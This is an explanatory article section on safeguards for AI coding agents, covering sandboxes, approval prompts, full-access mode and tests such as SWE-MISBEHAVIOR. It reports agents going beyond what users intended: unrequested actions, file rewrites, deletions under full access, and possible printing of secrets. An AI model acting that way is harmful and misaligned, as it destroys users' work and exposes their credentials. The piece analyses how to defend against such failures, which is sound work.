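Test scores from difficult cases don't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, for example by taking actions nobody had asked for, but that the absolute rates remain low.

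Even a low rate of destructive actions can affect many people. Suppose an agent does something seriously destructive in one session out of 10,000. Over a million sessions, about 100 users would lose work. Most users would never see it happen, which makes it easy to stop taking snapshots.

Failure rates can be compared directly only if they count the same unit, whether sessions, messages or actions. For example, if one in 10,000 actions fails and a session contains 200 actions, about 2% of sessions would be affected.

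### Sandboxes and approval prompts

A sandbox works even if the model ignores instructions, and its limits are easy to predict. Xu and Wu ran Codex CLI without its sandbox, but the default sandbox wouldn't have prevented the 20 rewrites because all the files were in the project folder.

Sandboxes also get in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI originally gave the cloud version of Codex no network access. Users wanted more choice, partly because agents sometimes need to download a missing package, so OpenAI now lets users allow particular sites for each project. It warns that network access can lead to leaked credentials. When Codex runs on the user's own machine and a command fails in the sandbox, the user can approve running it with full access. This solves the immediate problem but removes the protection for exactly the commands that the sandbox had blocked.

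An approval prompt is useful if the user can judge the command and has time to read it. If an agent runs 40 commands in a task and the user spends 15 seconds on each, approving them takes ten minutes. Zhong and colleagues found that many users respond by turning the prompts off. It is better to let ordinary commands run in a sandbox without approval and reserve the prompts for actions that a snapshot can't undo, such as deleting a database.

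The harness should also trigger requests for confirmation, because a model can fail to ask. In OpenAI's tests of whether its models ask for confirmation when operating a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions but only 0.93 for the general category.

Full-access mode removes both safeguards and was one of the conditions behind the GPT-5.6 deletions. A user who needs full access for one command should switch it off afterwards. When an agent has full access, the user needs backups outside the machine it can reach.

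### Which duty each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | Record the starting state | Preserve user work | Protect secrets | Clean up and verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Only if they ask for it | Good for simple priorities | Weak, since the agent can still read the file | Little effect in the one test |
| Narrower tools | No | Protect code outside the target | Only if they also restrict reading | Fewer leftover files when chosen for the task |
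| Training on user edits | No | Main purpose | No | Helps the agent undo only its own changes |
| Sandbox | No | Protects files outside the project | Can block uploads, but not what the harness sends to the provider | Limits where leftover files can be |
| Approval prompts | No | If the user spots the danger | If the user notices that a command will print a secret | No |

No safeguard in the table records the starting state by itself, but the harness could easily do it. The software that runs SWE-MISBEHAVIOR already keeps an original copy of each repository, lists what the agent changed and restores everything after the run. A harness for real projects would have to leave the user's later edits alone, but it could automatically record the starting state and compare it with the final state.

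The column on secrets has the least evidence. SWE-MISBEHAVIOR penalises agents for reading unnecessary files, but it doesn't measure whether they disclose what they read. Xu and Wu measured coding conventions, and OpenAI's destructive-action tests measure lost or overwritten work, so an agent could print `.env` and still get a perfect score on all three.
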